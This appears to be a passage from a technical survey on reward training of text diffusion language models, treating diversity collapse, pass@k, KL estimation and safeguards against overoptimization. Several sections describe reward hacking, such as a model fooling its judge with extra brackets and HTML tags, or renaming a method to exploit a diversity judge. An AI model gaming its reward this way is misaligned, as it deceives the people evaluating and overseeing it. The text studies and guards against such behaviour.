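### Why parallel sampling favours certainty

As in the "San Angeles" example, the model samples tokens in the same step independently of one another. Suppose it should end a sentence with either "red sunset", with probability $p$, or "dark cloud", with probability $1-p$. If it samples both words at once, the chance of a mixed phrase such as "dark sunset" is $2p(1-p)$.

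| Probability of "red sunset" | Entropy of each word (nats) | Mixed phrases if sampled together | Words that DiffusionGemma's rule accepts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 18% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 2% | 2 |

In the first two rows, one word uses up the entropy budget, so the sampler accepts only that word, the minimum for each pass. On the next pass, the model predicts the other word given the first. This avoids the mixed phrase and leaves both options possible, but takes an extra pass. In the last row, the sampler accepts both words immediately. Training for fewer passes therefore favours a model that nearly always writes "red sunset".

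A reward can push the same way even if it has no preference between the two phrases. Suppose both proper phrases earn 1 and a mixed phrase earns 0. When the model samples the words together, the expected reward is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2,$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$ and highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. An autoregressive model that has learned the two phrases earns 1 at any value of $p$, because it chooses the second word after seeing the first. In the image case, a tie between two outputs left any mixture of them optimal. Sampling in parallel can break that tie and make a single answer optimal, especially where several tokens depend on one another and the sampler has few steps.

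### Low entropy at a step and variety between samples

A model can be almost certain at most steps and still write very different answers. Let $x$ be the finished text and $s$ the partly denoised text at some step. The entropy of the finished text splits into two parts:

$$H(x) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[H(x \mid s)\big] + I(x; s).$$

The left side is the variety across samples. The first term on the right is the uncertainty remaining at that step, and the second, the mutual information, is how much the earlier random choices have already determined. If the sampler randomly picks "red" or "dark" in an early step, the second word is then certain. The remaining uncertainty is zero, but half of the samples still contain "dark cloud".

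DiffusionGemma's stopping rule measures only the remaining uncertainty. An average of 0.005 nats per token over 256 tokens adds up to 1.28 nats, the entropy of a choice among about 3.6 equally likely blocks. Meeting the rule therefore means that one block is nearly settled, regardless of how many other blocks the model might have written from a different start.

The starting noise could also supply variety, as it does in image models that sample with DDIM. DiffusionGemma starts each block from random tokens, so it could learn to write "red sunset" from some starts and "dark cloud" from others, with almost no uncertainty in either case. Whether it does this is unknown. A masked model starts from the same row of masks every time, so all its variety has to come from uncertain predictions during sampling. Low entropy in the first few steps is therefore a stronger warning of lost variety in a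 masked model.

The report's benchmark results cover accuracy, speed and length, but don't compare different answers to the same prompt. We therefore can't tell from the fall in entropy whether SD-RL made the answers more alike. Sampling a few dozen answers per prompt before and after SD-RL would settle this, and half of that comparison is already possible with the public weights.

### Repetition before any reward training

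Low entropy doesn't guarantee good text either. When the developers ran the checkpoint from before SD-RL with a limit of 48 steps, it often fell into repetitive loops. On a question about disease resistance in lupins, it correctly identified each gene's role, then repeated the digit 1 until it ran out of room and gave no final answer. On a physics question, it derived the right energy levels and checked them several times, then filled the rest of its output with closing parentheses, again giving no final answer.

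Repeated text is easy to predict, so the entropy collapsed as soon as a loop began. The sampler used low entropy as the signal that a block was finished, so it stopped early, which made the broken checkpoint look efficient. A developer who tracked only the number of steps would have thought the model had improved.

SD-RL removed most of these loops, although the final model still occasionally repeats a common word such as "the". The loops appeared before reward training and came from denoising in too few steps, unlike the repetitive film reviews described earlier, which came from training on a sentiment reward. Entropy was low in both the loops and the improved answers that replaced them.

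### Falling pass@k in autoregressive models

The best evidence on variety in language models comes from autoregressive models trained on verifiable rewards. Researchers usually measure it with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large $k$, pass@$k$ depends mostly on how many problems the model can solve at all, so it falls when training removes rare but successful approaches. It measures variety only indirectly, because a model that always repeats one correct solution to each problem scores perfectly.

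*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and database queries. Pass@k fell with GRPO, with or without the usual KL penalty, and the trained models still solved only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. As with images, the penalty does little to preserve variety. If a model drops an approach it used 10% of the time and keeps the others in proportion, the KL is only $\log(1/0.9) \approx 0.11$.

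Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the decline to what the training updates are used for. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of competition problems for 20 epochs, or passes through the data, with eight answers per problem. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

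Suppose one of the eight answers to a problem is right, which suggests that $p$ is about 1/8. Then pass@256 is $1 - (7/8)^{256}$, which is only about $10^{-15}$ below 1, so more training on this problem can't noticeably raise it. The training still concentrates probability on the correct approach that the model samples most. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. By the end of the run, problems with at least seven correct answers out of eight accounted for 64% of the training weight, up from 16%.

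The argument slightly understates the possible gain. A problem with a true $p$ of 0.01 has an 8% chance of yielding a correct answer in eight tries, and its pass@256 is 92%, so training could still add a few points. But an experiment by Chen and colleagues supports the main claim. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult tests. Updates on problems with higher success rates led to progressively larger declines.

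They also found that ordinary training made some previously unsolved problems solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable. The average can therefore fall even when a model gains new abilities.

The formula for pass@k is the same for text diffusion models, so overtraining should affect them too. The remedy may be harder to apply, because when all eight answers are wrong, training can only make wrong answers less likely, and lowering an ELBO doesn't reliably lower the probability it bounds. The reward experiments on text diffusion reported above measured accuracy, not pass@k, so they can't confirm any of this. Sudoku would also be a poor test, since a proper puzzle has only one solution.

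### When falling entropy is harmless

Some loss of entropy is simply the result of making fewer mistakes. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, split the entropy of a model's answers by correctness. With accuracy $a$, entropy $H^+$ among correct answers and $H^-$ among wrong ones,

$$H = h(a) + a\,H^+ + (1-a)\,H^-,$$

where $h(a) = -a \log a - (1-a)\log(1-a)$ is never more than 0.69. In their experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Take $H^+ = 20$ and $H^- = 80$. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80% and both groups stay as varied as before, total entropy falls from 56.7 to 32.5. That is a drop of 43% with no loss of variety among the correct answers.

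Part of DiffusionGemma's fall in entropy may be harmless in this way, since its answers did improve. Shorter answers also have fewer tokens in which to differ, but that doesn't explain why the average entropy per token fell.

Huang and colleagues also identify a harmful cause of entropy loss that doesn't depend on the reward. Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, both earn the same reward, and chance makes one of them more common in a batch. The update might shift the split to 60/40 or, with equal probability, to 40/60. On average neither answer gains, but the entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. Over many updates these losses add up. They prove that the expected entropy falls under such updates if entropy is a concave function of the weights along each update. They also observed the decline in a run that penalized every answer equally.

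This is a particular concern for text diffusion, because estimating an ELBO from a few random masks adds noise to every update. If the result carries over, noisier estimates would make variety fall faster, even in runs that never collapse. That is an inference from the mathematics, and it applies only if the noise averages close to zero.

### Latent and continuous diffusion

Diffusion can also help preserve variety when it works on something other than tokens. *LaDi-RL* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to generate a plan for the solution as a block of continuous vectors, called latents. An autoregressive model then writes the answer from this plan. For each problem, the method samples four plans and four answers per plan. It trains the diffusion model on the average reward of each plan's four answers, and the autoregressive model on the differences between those rewards.

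They compared this method with other kinds of reinforcement learning on programming tests. GPT-5 judged what share of the sampled solutions used distinct strategies.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@128 | Distinct strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 60.6% | 76.4% | 0.29 |
| GRPO on tokens | 67.7% | 73.2% | 0.18 |
| SofT-GRPO (noise in token embeddings) | 66.1% | 71.4% | 0.22 |
| LaVAE-RL (latent plans without diffusion) | 35.2% | 44.6% | 0.40 |
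| LaDi-RL | 77.1% | 86.1% | 0.52 |

GRPO on tokens improved single answers but lowered pass@128, as in the other autoregressive studies. LaDi-RL improved both and produced more distinct strategies than the original model. LaVAE-RL's solutions were varied but mostly wrong.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion. During training, LaDi-RL pushes the plans for a problem apart with an artificial repulsive force. Removing this force lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4 points, but Kang and colleagues don't report the effect on pass@128 or on the number of strategies. LaDi-RL also starts from a model that had already learned to use latent plans, and it had part of its advantage at large $k$ before the reward training. Because an autoregressive model writes the text, the result is also weak evidence about models that fill in many tokens at once.

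Sigma, the continuous text diffusion model of Yang and colleagues, is closer to the models in question, but they didn't train it on a reward. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the 3-billion-parameter version's lead over a comparable masked model grew with the number of samples. Sigma used the deterministic DDIM sampler for this test, so the variety between samples within a block came only from the starting noise.

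Yang and colleagues also distilled this model to write a block of 32 tokens in 4 or 8 passes. They report that the distilled version was as varied as its 256-step teacher, and that with 256 samples it solved about as many MBPP problems as the original model. Faster sampling therefore doesn't have to reduce variety, at least in a continuous model. So if SD-RL did make DiffusionGemma's answers more alike, the reward is a more likely cause than faster sampling. The comparison is limited, though, because Sigma can pass small differences in its noise through every step, while DiffusionGemma has to choose whole tokens between steps.

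### Does the order of decoding matter?

A masked model can fill in tokens in any order, but this freedom can reduce the range of problems it solves. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compared two ways of sampling from LLaDA, Dream and LLaDA 1.5 on two mathematics and two programming tests. The usual sampler keeps the most confident tokens first, while the other forces the same model to write from left to right. Left-to-right decoding gave better pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, and the problems that the usual sampler could solve were largely a subset of those solved from left to right. With many attempts, the models solved fewer problems as the sampler was given more freedom to choose positions.

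*Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) summarizes one explanation, which is that the sampler skips the points where solutions branch and fills them in later. Suppose a proof could continue with "by induction" or "by contradiction". A left-to-right model has to choose at that point, and the choice varies between samples. A model that fills in the easy tokens first may complete later lines that suit only induction, so "by induction" is the only choice that fits when it returns to the gap.

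This narrowing occurs in the sampler, before any reward training. It would make later training worse, because a model that rarely produces the proof by contradiction would rarely be rewarded for it.

But left to right isn't always the best order. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) tested masked models on problems with known dependencies. The models did better on long additions when they started from the last digit, because each carry affects the digit to its left, while the confident-first order suited Sudoku. The paper also found that training a model to match its own confident order can reinforce its errors. A model trained this way, with a method called PAPL, remained inaccurate on long additions even when the sampler started from the last digit.

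Free order has benefits too. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) asked models to put the answer before the reasoning. Autoregressive models became much less accurate, while masked models lost little accuracy because they tend to leave the uncertain answer masked until the reasoning is largely in place. Both of these papers measured accuracy, not variety, so they don't contradict the pass@k result. They do suggest that forcing every model to write from left to right would lose these benefits.

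The harm may come from committing to confident tokens too early rather than from free order itself. Sigma updates all the tokens in a block together and is less left-to-right than masked models that decode by confidence, yet its pass@k still rises well with more samples. DiffusionGemma accepts its most confident tokens first, so it may avoid branching points as LLaDA does. It can revise a token until the block is finished, but a model that gives its first choice a probability near 1 will seldom do so.

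## Which mitigations carry over from images to text?

Combined rewards, held-out rewards and early stopping need only finished outputs, so they carry over to text diffusion with the least change. A KL penalty also carries over, but developers must estimate it from noisy bounds or replace it with something they can compute. Reward smoothing, diversity bonuses and penalties on early denoising steps rely on properties of images that text lacks, so each needs a substitute.

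In the table, "no" means that no published test seems to exist.

| Image remedy | Failure it addresses | Change needed for text | Tested on a text diffusion model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rewards | Exploiting the flaws of one reward | Text rewards with different flaws | No controlled comparison |
| Held-out reward and early stopping | Overoptimization | A second text reward model, trained on other data | Held-out scores on DNA and proteins, but no stopping rule for text |
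| Reward for intact objects | Defects the main reward misses | Checks for repetition, missing endings and similar faults | No |
| KL penalty | Drift and reward hacking | An estimate from masked text | Yes, on LLaDA, Dream and DiffusionGemma |
| KL penalty on suspicious outputs only | Hacking, with less slowing of training | Extra text reward models and a KL estimate for each answer | No |
| Repaired clipping | Updates that are too large | Different formulas, such as StableDRL's | Yes, on LLaDA |
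| Mixing in the reference model during sampling | Diversity collapse | A rule for when each model should dominate | No |
| Smoothed reward | Narrow peaks in the reward | Small changes to the weights instead of the output | No, only on autoregressive models |
| Shifted prompt embedding | One known bias | A different correction, unless the reward compares embeddings | No |
| Diversity bonus | Diversity collapse | A measure of meaning | No |
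| Stronger penalty in early steps | Diversity collapse | An equivalent of "early" | No |

### Remedies that need only finished text

Developers can add text rewards together just as they add image rewards, but the model may then improve mainly on the easiest one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained autoregressive models on school mathematics with one reward for the right answer and another for the required format. Without regularization, the smallest model learned mainly to follow the format and reached 52.1% accuracy. With gradient regularization, it followed the format slightly less well but reached 56.2%. Developers could remove this shortcut by rewarding a correct answer only when the format is right, with no separate reward for format.

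Checks for known faults are easier to write for text than for images. A short program can find repeated phrases and missing end markers, the two faults that appeared when a masked model was trained on a sentiment reward alone. Such checks should supplement a held-out reward, because a model that can no longer use one exploit may learn another.

### Estimating the KL from masked text

According to *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), reweighting a model by its reward under a KL penalty works almost the same way in discrete diffusion, because neither the objective nor the target requires continuous data. The computation differs because each denoising step of an image model is Gaussian, which gives the KL a simple formula, while developers of text models usually work from evidence lower bounds (ELBOs).

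Ou and colleagues start with an answer $x$ of $L$ tokens, sampled from the trained model. They hide a random number of its tokens, then run the trained model and the reference model on the same masked text. With $K$ masks, the estimated difference in log-probability is

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{L}{l_k}\sum_{i \in M_k}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^i \mid x_{(k)})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^i \mid x_{(k)})},$$

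where $M_k$ is the set of $l_k$ positions that mask $k$ hides and $x_{(k)}$ is the masked text. $K$ is typically between two and four.

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens. The first mask hides 50 of them, and their log-probabilities add up to −20 under the trained model and −23 under the reference. The difference of 3, scaled by 200/50, gives 12. A second mask hides 100 tokens, with sums of −48 and −50. The difference of 2, scaled by 200/100, gives 4. Averaging the two results gives the estimate $D = 8$, but either mask alone would have given a very different number.

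KL estimates are noisy even for autoregressive models, whose probabilities are exact. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that the usual estimate from sampled texts varies widely and can be negative, although the true KL never is. In text diffusion models, random masks add a second source of noise. Squaring $D$ keeps the penalty from going negative but turns the noise into a bias. If two models have the same ELBO for an answer and the noise in $D$ has a variance of 9, then $D^2/2$ averages 4.5 instead of 0. Using the same masks for both models reduces this bias.

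Sampling more masks reduces the noise but not the error from the bound itself. Suppose the true log-probability of an answer is −50 under the trained model and −60 under the reference, while the ELBOs are −62 and −64. The true difference is 10, but a noiseless estimate gives 2. If the reference had the looser bound, the estimate would be too high instead.

The estimate can also give the wrong gradient. Ou and colleagues' run with the plain difference $D$ as the penalty collapsed. With exact probabilities, $D$ would have had no effect on average, since

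$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big] = \sum_x \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

With ELBOs, the penalty may do harm. The log-probability is the ELBO plus a gap, so if the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, lowering the ELBO must widen the gap. The penalty then shrinks without bringing the model closer to the reference. This would explain why the estimated KL in that run fell far below zero while the gradients kept growing.

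The estimate $D^2/2$ avoids this because its gradient includes a factor of $D$. It lowers the probability of answers that the trained model favours more than the reference does, and its average gradient is correct when the probabilities are exact. The third common estimate, $e^{-D} - 1 + D$, gives on average the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction, from the reference to the trained model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also finds that this third estimate gives biased gradients in autoregressive training.

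*MDPO* (2025), which trains a masked model on the sampler's own steps, found little difference between the last two estimates and chose the square for simplicity. The two nearly agree when $D$ is small (0.0050 and 0.0052 at $D = -0.1$). The choice matters most when $D$ covers a whole answer and can reach 10 or more.

### Other ways to stay near the reference model

Text diffusion models allow one kind of KL divergence to be computed exactly. Given the same partly noised text, the model being trained and the reference model each assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary at every position, so developers can compare these distributions directly. Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026), in *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, used this kind of KL penalty on DiffusionGemma. They first distilled several specialized teachers into one model, then trained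 it on rewards while penalizing it for moving away from the distilled version.

| Version | Tool calls | Mathematics | MMLU-Pro with reasoning, change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 70.2% | 72.5% | – |
| Reward training, no penalty | 88.6% | 69.7% | −0.71 |
| Reward training with penalty | 88.4% | 70.1% | +0.27 |

The first two columns are for 24 denoising steps. MMLU-Pro is a broad knowledge test that was not part of the reward. The penalty barely reduced performance on tool calls and restored it on MMLU-Pro, but not on mathematics. Lu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. To save memory, they also left two teachers out of the run with the penalty. The other run had used those teachers for 0.6% of its tool-call groups and 1.8% of its mathematics groups.

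They adjusted the penalty's weight $\beta$ at every step to keep the penalty's gradient a tenth the size of the main gradient. The weight varied 216-fold within a single run, so a fixed $\beta$ would have had a very uneven influence. In image models, *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) also reports less hacking with an adaptive KL penalty.

Comparing single predictions doesn't fully control the model's final text. Small differences can add up over many steps, and a slight change in confidence can alter the order in which the sampler fills positions. The KL term also depends on which tokens are compared. In *Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared LLaDA with its reference model in two ways. When they used only the tokens that the sampler revealed next, about 2% of the answer, the KL term spiked sharply.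 It was much steadier when they used all the hidden tokens that the model gave a probability of at least 0.2. Dream's KL rose quickly during training, so they gave it a stronger penalty ($\beta = 0.04$).

Gromadskii and colleagues instead use their helper network to bound the KL of finished texts from above. They show that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{helper}}(x) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big] \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

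if the helper is perfect. A perfect helper's ELBO equals the true log-probability, and the reference model's ELBO can't exceed its own log-probability, so the difference never understates the KL.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because an imperfect helper lowers the estimate and training applies the penalty to predictions from partway through sampling. But when Gromadskii and colleagues masked finished DNA sequences instead, the share of accessible sequences fell from 95.3% to 52.5%.

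Penalizing the KL divergence in the opposite direction may be easier and better for variety. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li and colleagues penalized $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)$ using answers the reference model generated before training. This penalty grows when the trained model stops producing something the reference model produces. They applied it only to prompts that the original model almost always solved, leaving the trained model free to explore on harder ones. In autoregressive models, this method beat ordinary GRPO on both pass@1 and pass@k.

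For text diffusion, the ELBO gives a bound in the useful direction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta) \;\le\; -H(p_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x)\big].$$

The entropy $H(p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ doesn't depend on the trained weights, so developers could lower this bound by mixing the reference model's answers into training with the ordinary denoising loss. They wouldn't need to keep the reference model in memory. Nobody seems to have tested whether this preserves variety in text diffusion.

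Some methods have no separate KL term. *wd1* (Tang, Dolga and colleagues, 2025) derives weights for the sampled answers from a KL-penalized objective, so each update needs one probability estimate instead of the three GRPO needs. In the derivation, the answers come from a blend of the previous and reference models, but the algorithm as printed samples from the previous model alone, so the reference model has no influence. In GDSD, the later method from Tang and colleagues, the penalty for moving away from the previous model replaces clipping.

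*DiFFPO* (Zhao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) dropped the KL penalty because earlier work on an autoregressive model had found that it matters little for reasoning. This is reasonable when the reward checks the answer and accuracy is the only goal. That finding is a poor reason to drop the penalty when the model has other skills to keep, or when the reward is learned, given how quickly Gromadskii and colleagues' reward-only runs degenerated.

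A penalty may only delay overoptimization, as it sometimes does in image models. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) trained autoregressive models to be more certain of their answers, which caused answer length to collapse. A small KL penalty slowed the collapse only moderately.

### Combining distillation with a reward

Developers of text diffusion models usually want speed as well as quality, so several combine reward training with distillation into fewer steps. Image researchers have done the same, and *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) describes methods in which the distillation loss also acts as a regularizer.

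Whether distillation protects a text model should depend on the teacher. Gromadskii and colleagues keep the model close to a frozen reference, and their model samples in up to 32 times fewer steps. In the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the teacher is the current model itself, so the teacher's outputs come to include any exploit the model learns. That kind of distillation makes the model faster but doesn't keep it close to its starting point.

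Lu and colleagues use teachers to help with hard prompts. If some of the model's eight answers pass the check, the model learns from the reward. If all eight fail but a teacher succeeds, it imitates the teacher. Otherwise they skip the prompt. In principle this solves the problem of having only wrong answers to learn from, but the tool-call teacher solved less than 1% of the prompts where all eight answers had failed.

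DiFFPO also speeds up generation by training the sampler together with the model. For each prompt, the model sets an entropy threshold that determines how many tokens to reveal at once. Joint training gave better accuracy with fewer passes than training the model alone.

Teacher models trained on a narrow reward can pass their weaknesses on to the students distilled from them. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation in Diffusion Models* (Chow, Zhang et al., 2026) found that in image models, such training raised the teachers' target scores by up to 28.2% but lowered their students' scores on held-out editing tasks by up to 42.5%. Developers of text models should therefore test a distilled model on tasks its teachers weren't trained for.

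### Smoothing a reward without pixels

Text has no equivalent of the tiny pixel changes that smooth an image reward. Ackermann and colleagues smooth over the model's weights instead and maximize

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the average reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot, which may be a sign that the model has found a narrow peak where the reward is wrong. They estimate the penalty's gradient by comparing the ordinary policy gradient at two nearby settings of the weights, so the reward needn't be differentiable. An update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, which is small next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

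They tested the method on autoregressive models, with a small language model judging answers to school mathematics problems. Without regularization, a model learned to mislead the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. True accuracy after training was:

| Regularization | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0% | 67.8% |

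These are large gains, and the method needs only a policy gradient, which text diffusion training also uses. But text diffusion estimates that gradient from a few random masks. The resulting noise makes the gradient look larger, so the penalty might respond to the masks more than to the reward. Using the same masks at both settings of the weights should help. The theory behind the method also assumes Gaussian outputs and a distance between answers, which Ackermann and colleagues admit is hard to define for language. And if a reward model is wrong over a broad region, there is no narrow peak for the method to detect.

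The same paper gives a new argument for periodically replacing the reference model, as GARDO does for images. On a summarization task, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time when the reference model was replaced and 62.2% when it was fixed. No weaker penalty with a fixed reference model matched the higher figure, although in theory replacement only weakens the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found that once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model is more accurate. Replacing the reference model after that point may therefore do more than weaken the penalty.

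### Rewarding different ideas

A diversity bonus for text can easily reward the wrong thing. Suppose a prompt asks how a city could reduce traffic, and the model gives four answers. A proposes a congestion charge, B proposes the same charge in other words, C proposes more buses, and D is nonsense. GARDO's bonus multiplies each positive advantage by the distance to the nearest other answer. With invented numbers, and advantages that are simply the reward minus the group's average:

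| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Distance in wording | Weighted advantage | Distance in meaning | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.45 | 0.90 | −0.45 | 0.95 | −0.45 |

When the bonus is based on wording, C gains hardly anything over A and B, which express the same idea, so the model could get most of the bonus by paraphrasing. C gets ten times as much reinforcement as A or B when the bonus is based on meaning.

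Multiplying is safer than adding the distance in meaning to the reward, which would give D a score of 1.15 and A only 0.85, so nonsense would beat a sensible answer. With GARDO's rule, D gains nothing because its advantage is negative. This protection disappears if the reward model overrates D, since the most unusual answer would then get the largest bonus. A diversity bonus therefore needs a reward model that reliably gives nonsense low scores.

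The right measure of meaning depends on the task. For code, developers can compare which algorithm each program uses. For open questions, they can have a language model judge group answers that make the same proposal. In mathematics, the judge has to compare methods, because all correct solutions share the same final answer and only wrong ones would differ. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so asking the judge to sort the whole group at once takes much less compute than asking it about each pair.

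None of this depends on how the model generates text, so there's no technical obstacle to using such a bonus in text diffusion. The main risk is that the model learns to exploit the judge of meaning, for example by giving the same method a new name.

### What counts as early in a text?

A stronger early penalty preserves variety in images because the early steps determine most of the composition. Chow and colleagues similarly found that early steps in image editing fixed about 80% of the direction of the final edit.

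In text, the step number is a poor guide to which choices matter, because a sampler that starts with the tokens the model is most confident about may leave an important choice until late. He, Chen and colleagues found that LLaDA and Dream gave most tokens a probability above 0.9 when revealing them. The few uncertain tokens had far more influence on the reasoning. These were often connecting words in mathematics and instruction verbs in code.

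For text, the better equivalent of an early step is therefore one where the model is uncertain. Developers could apply a stronger KL penalty where the reference model gives several tokens substantial probability, and a weaker one where it is nearly certain. They could also adapt the sampler that mixes the trained and reference models so that the reference model decides the uncertain tokens. He, Chen and colleagues already choose steps with low average confidence for their updates, but to learn more from each answer rather than to preserve variety. They also warn that these steps reveal few tokens, which makes estimates from them unstable.

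DiffusionGemma separates early and late steps more clearly. Its sampler starts each block at a temperature of 0.8, which allows less likely tokens, and lowers it to 0.4 by the end. But the sampler can still revise early tokens, and the first block of a long answer may matter more than any step within later blocks.

Before designing a penalty, developers could repeat the image experiment with text, generating samples that share their first steps and then diverge, and counting the distinct answers. If sharing only the first quarter of the steps already makes the answers similar, the remedy used for images should need little change for text.

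### A monitoring plan

Because none of these remedies is certain to work, developers need to notice when a run starts to go wrong. The following plan is an illustration, not a published protocol. It uses 200 prompts that never appear in training, with 8 answers to each, and a check every 50 updates. Each check records:

- **Training reward:** the average score from the reward model used in training.
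- **Held-out reward:** the average from a second reward model with a different base model and different preference data.
- **Length:** the average number of tokens.
- **Repetition:** the share of four-token strings that already occurred earlier in the same answer.
- **Distinct answers:** the number of groups with different meanings among the 8 answers, averaged over prompts.

The sampler settings and hardware should stay the same across checkpoints. Lu and colleagues saw the same DiffusionGemma checkpoint score 65.6% on one machine and 67.8% on another. Comparing checkpoints prompt by prompt also reduces noise. If the change in held-out reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 across 200 prompts, the standard error of the average change is $0.5/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.035$, so an average fall of 0.10 is unlikely to be chance.

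Training stops when any one of these limits is broken at two checks in a row:

- The held-out reward is at least 0.10 below its best value while the training reward is higher than it was at that point.
- The average length is more than 1.5 times its starting value.
- Repetition is above 3%.
- The number of distinct answers is below 70% of its starting value.

These invented readings trigger the rule, with both rewards measured as the change from the start:

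| Update | Training reward | Held-out reward | Length | Repetition | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 310 | 1.0% | 5.2 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 322 | 1.1% | 5.1 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 341 | 1.1% | 4.8 |
| 150 | 1.05 | 0.63 | 366 | 1.3% | 4.4 |
| 200 | 1.27 | 0.66 | 402 | 1.6% | 4.0 |
| 250 | 1.46 | 0.60 | 455 | 2.4% | 3.5 |
| 300 | 1.63 | 0.54 | 521 | 3.9% | 3.0 |

The limit for distinct answers is 70% of 5.2, or 3.64. The readings at updates 250 and 300 are both below it, so the run stops at 300. The other three measures first cross their limits at update 300. A developer who used only the two rewards would have trained until at least update 350.

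The developer then goes back to update 200, which has the highest held-out reward of the checkpoints that stayed within all the limits. The training reward was still rising, so the problem is overoptimization rather than training collapse. A sensible next run would start from update 200 with a stronger KL penalty, an additional reward or a diversity bonus.

Averages can hide losses on some prompts. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a model on competition mathematics without regularization, its accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems fell from 15.2% to 14.3% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. The 200 prompts are therefore worth splitting by difficulty and type. Someone should also read the 20 answers that rank much higher on the training reward than on the held-out one, since new exploits are most likely to appear there.

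Each check requires 1,600 more answers. Lu and colleagues generated 64 answers per update, or 3,200 in 50 updates, so checking every 50 updates would increase sampling by half. The proportional increase would be smaller in larger runs. Because the held-out reward helps to choose the checkpoint, its score for that checkpoint will be slightly too high. The final comparison with the original model should therefore use new prompts and human raters.
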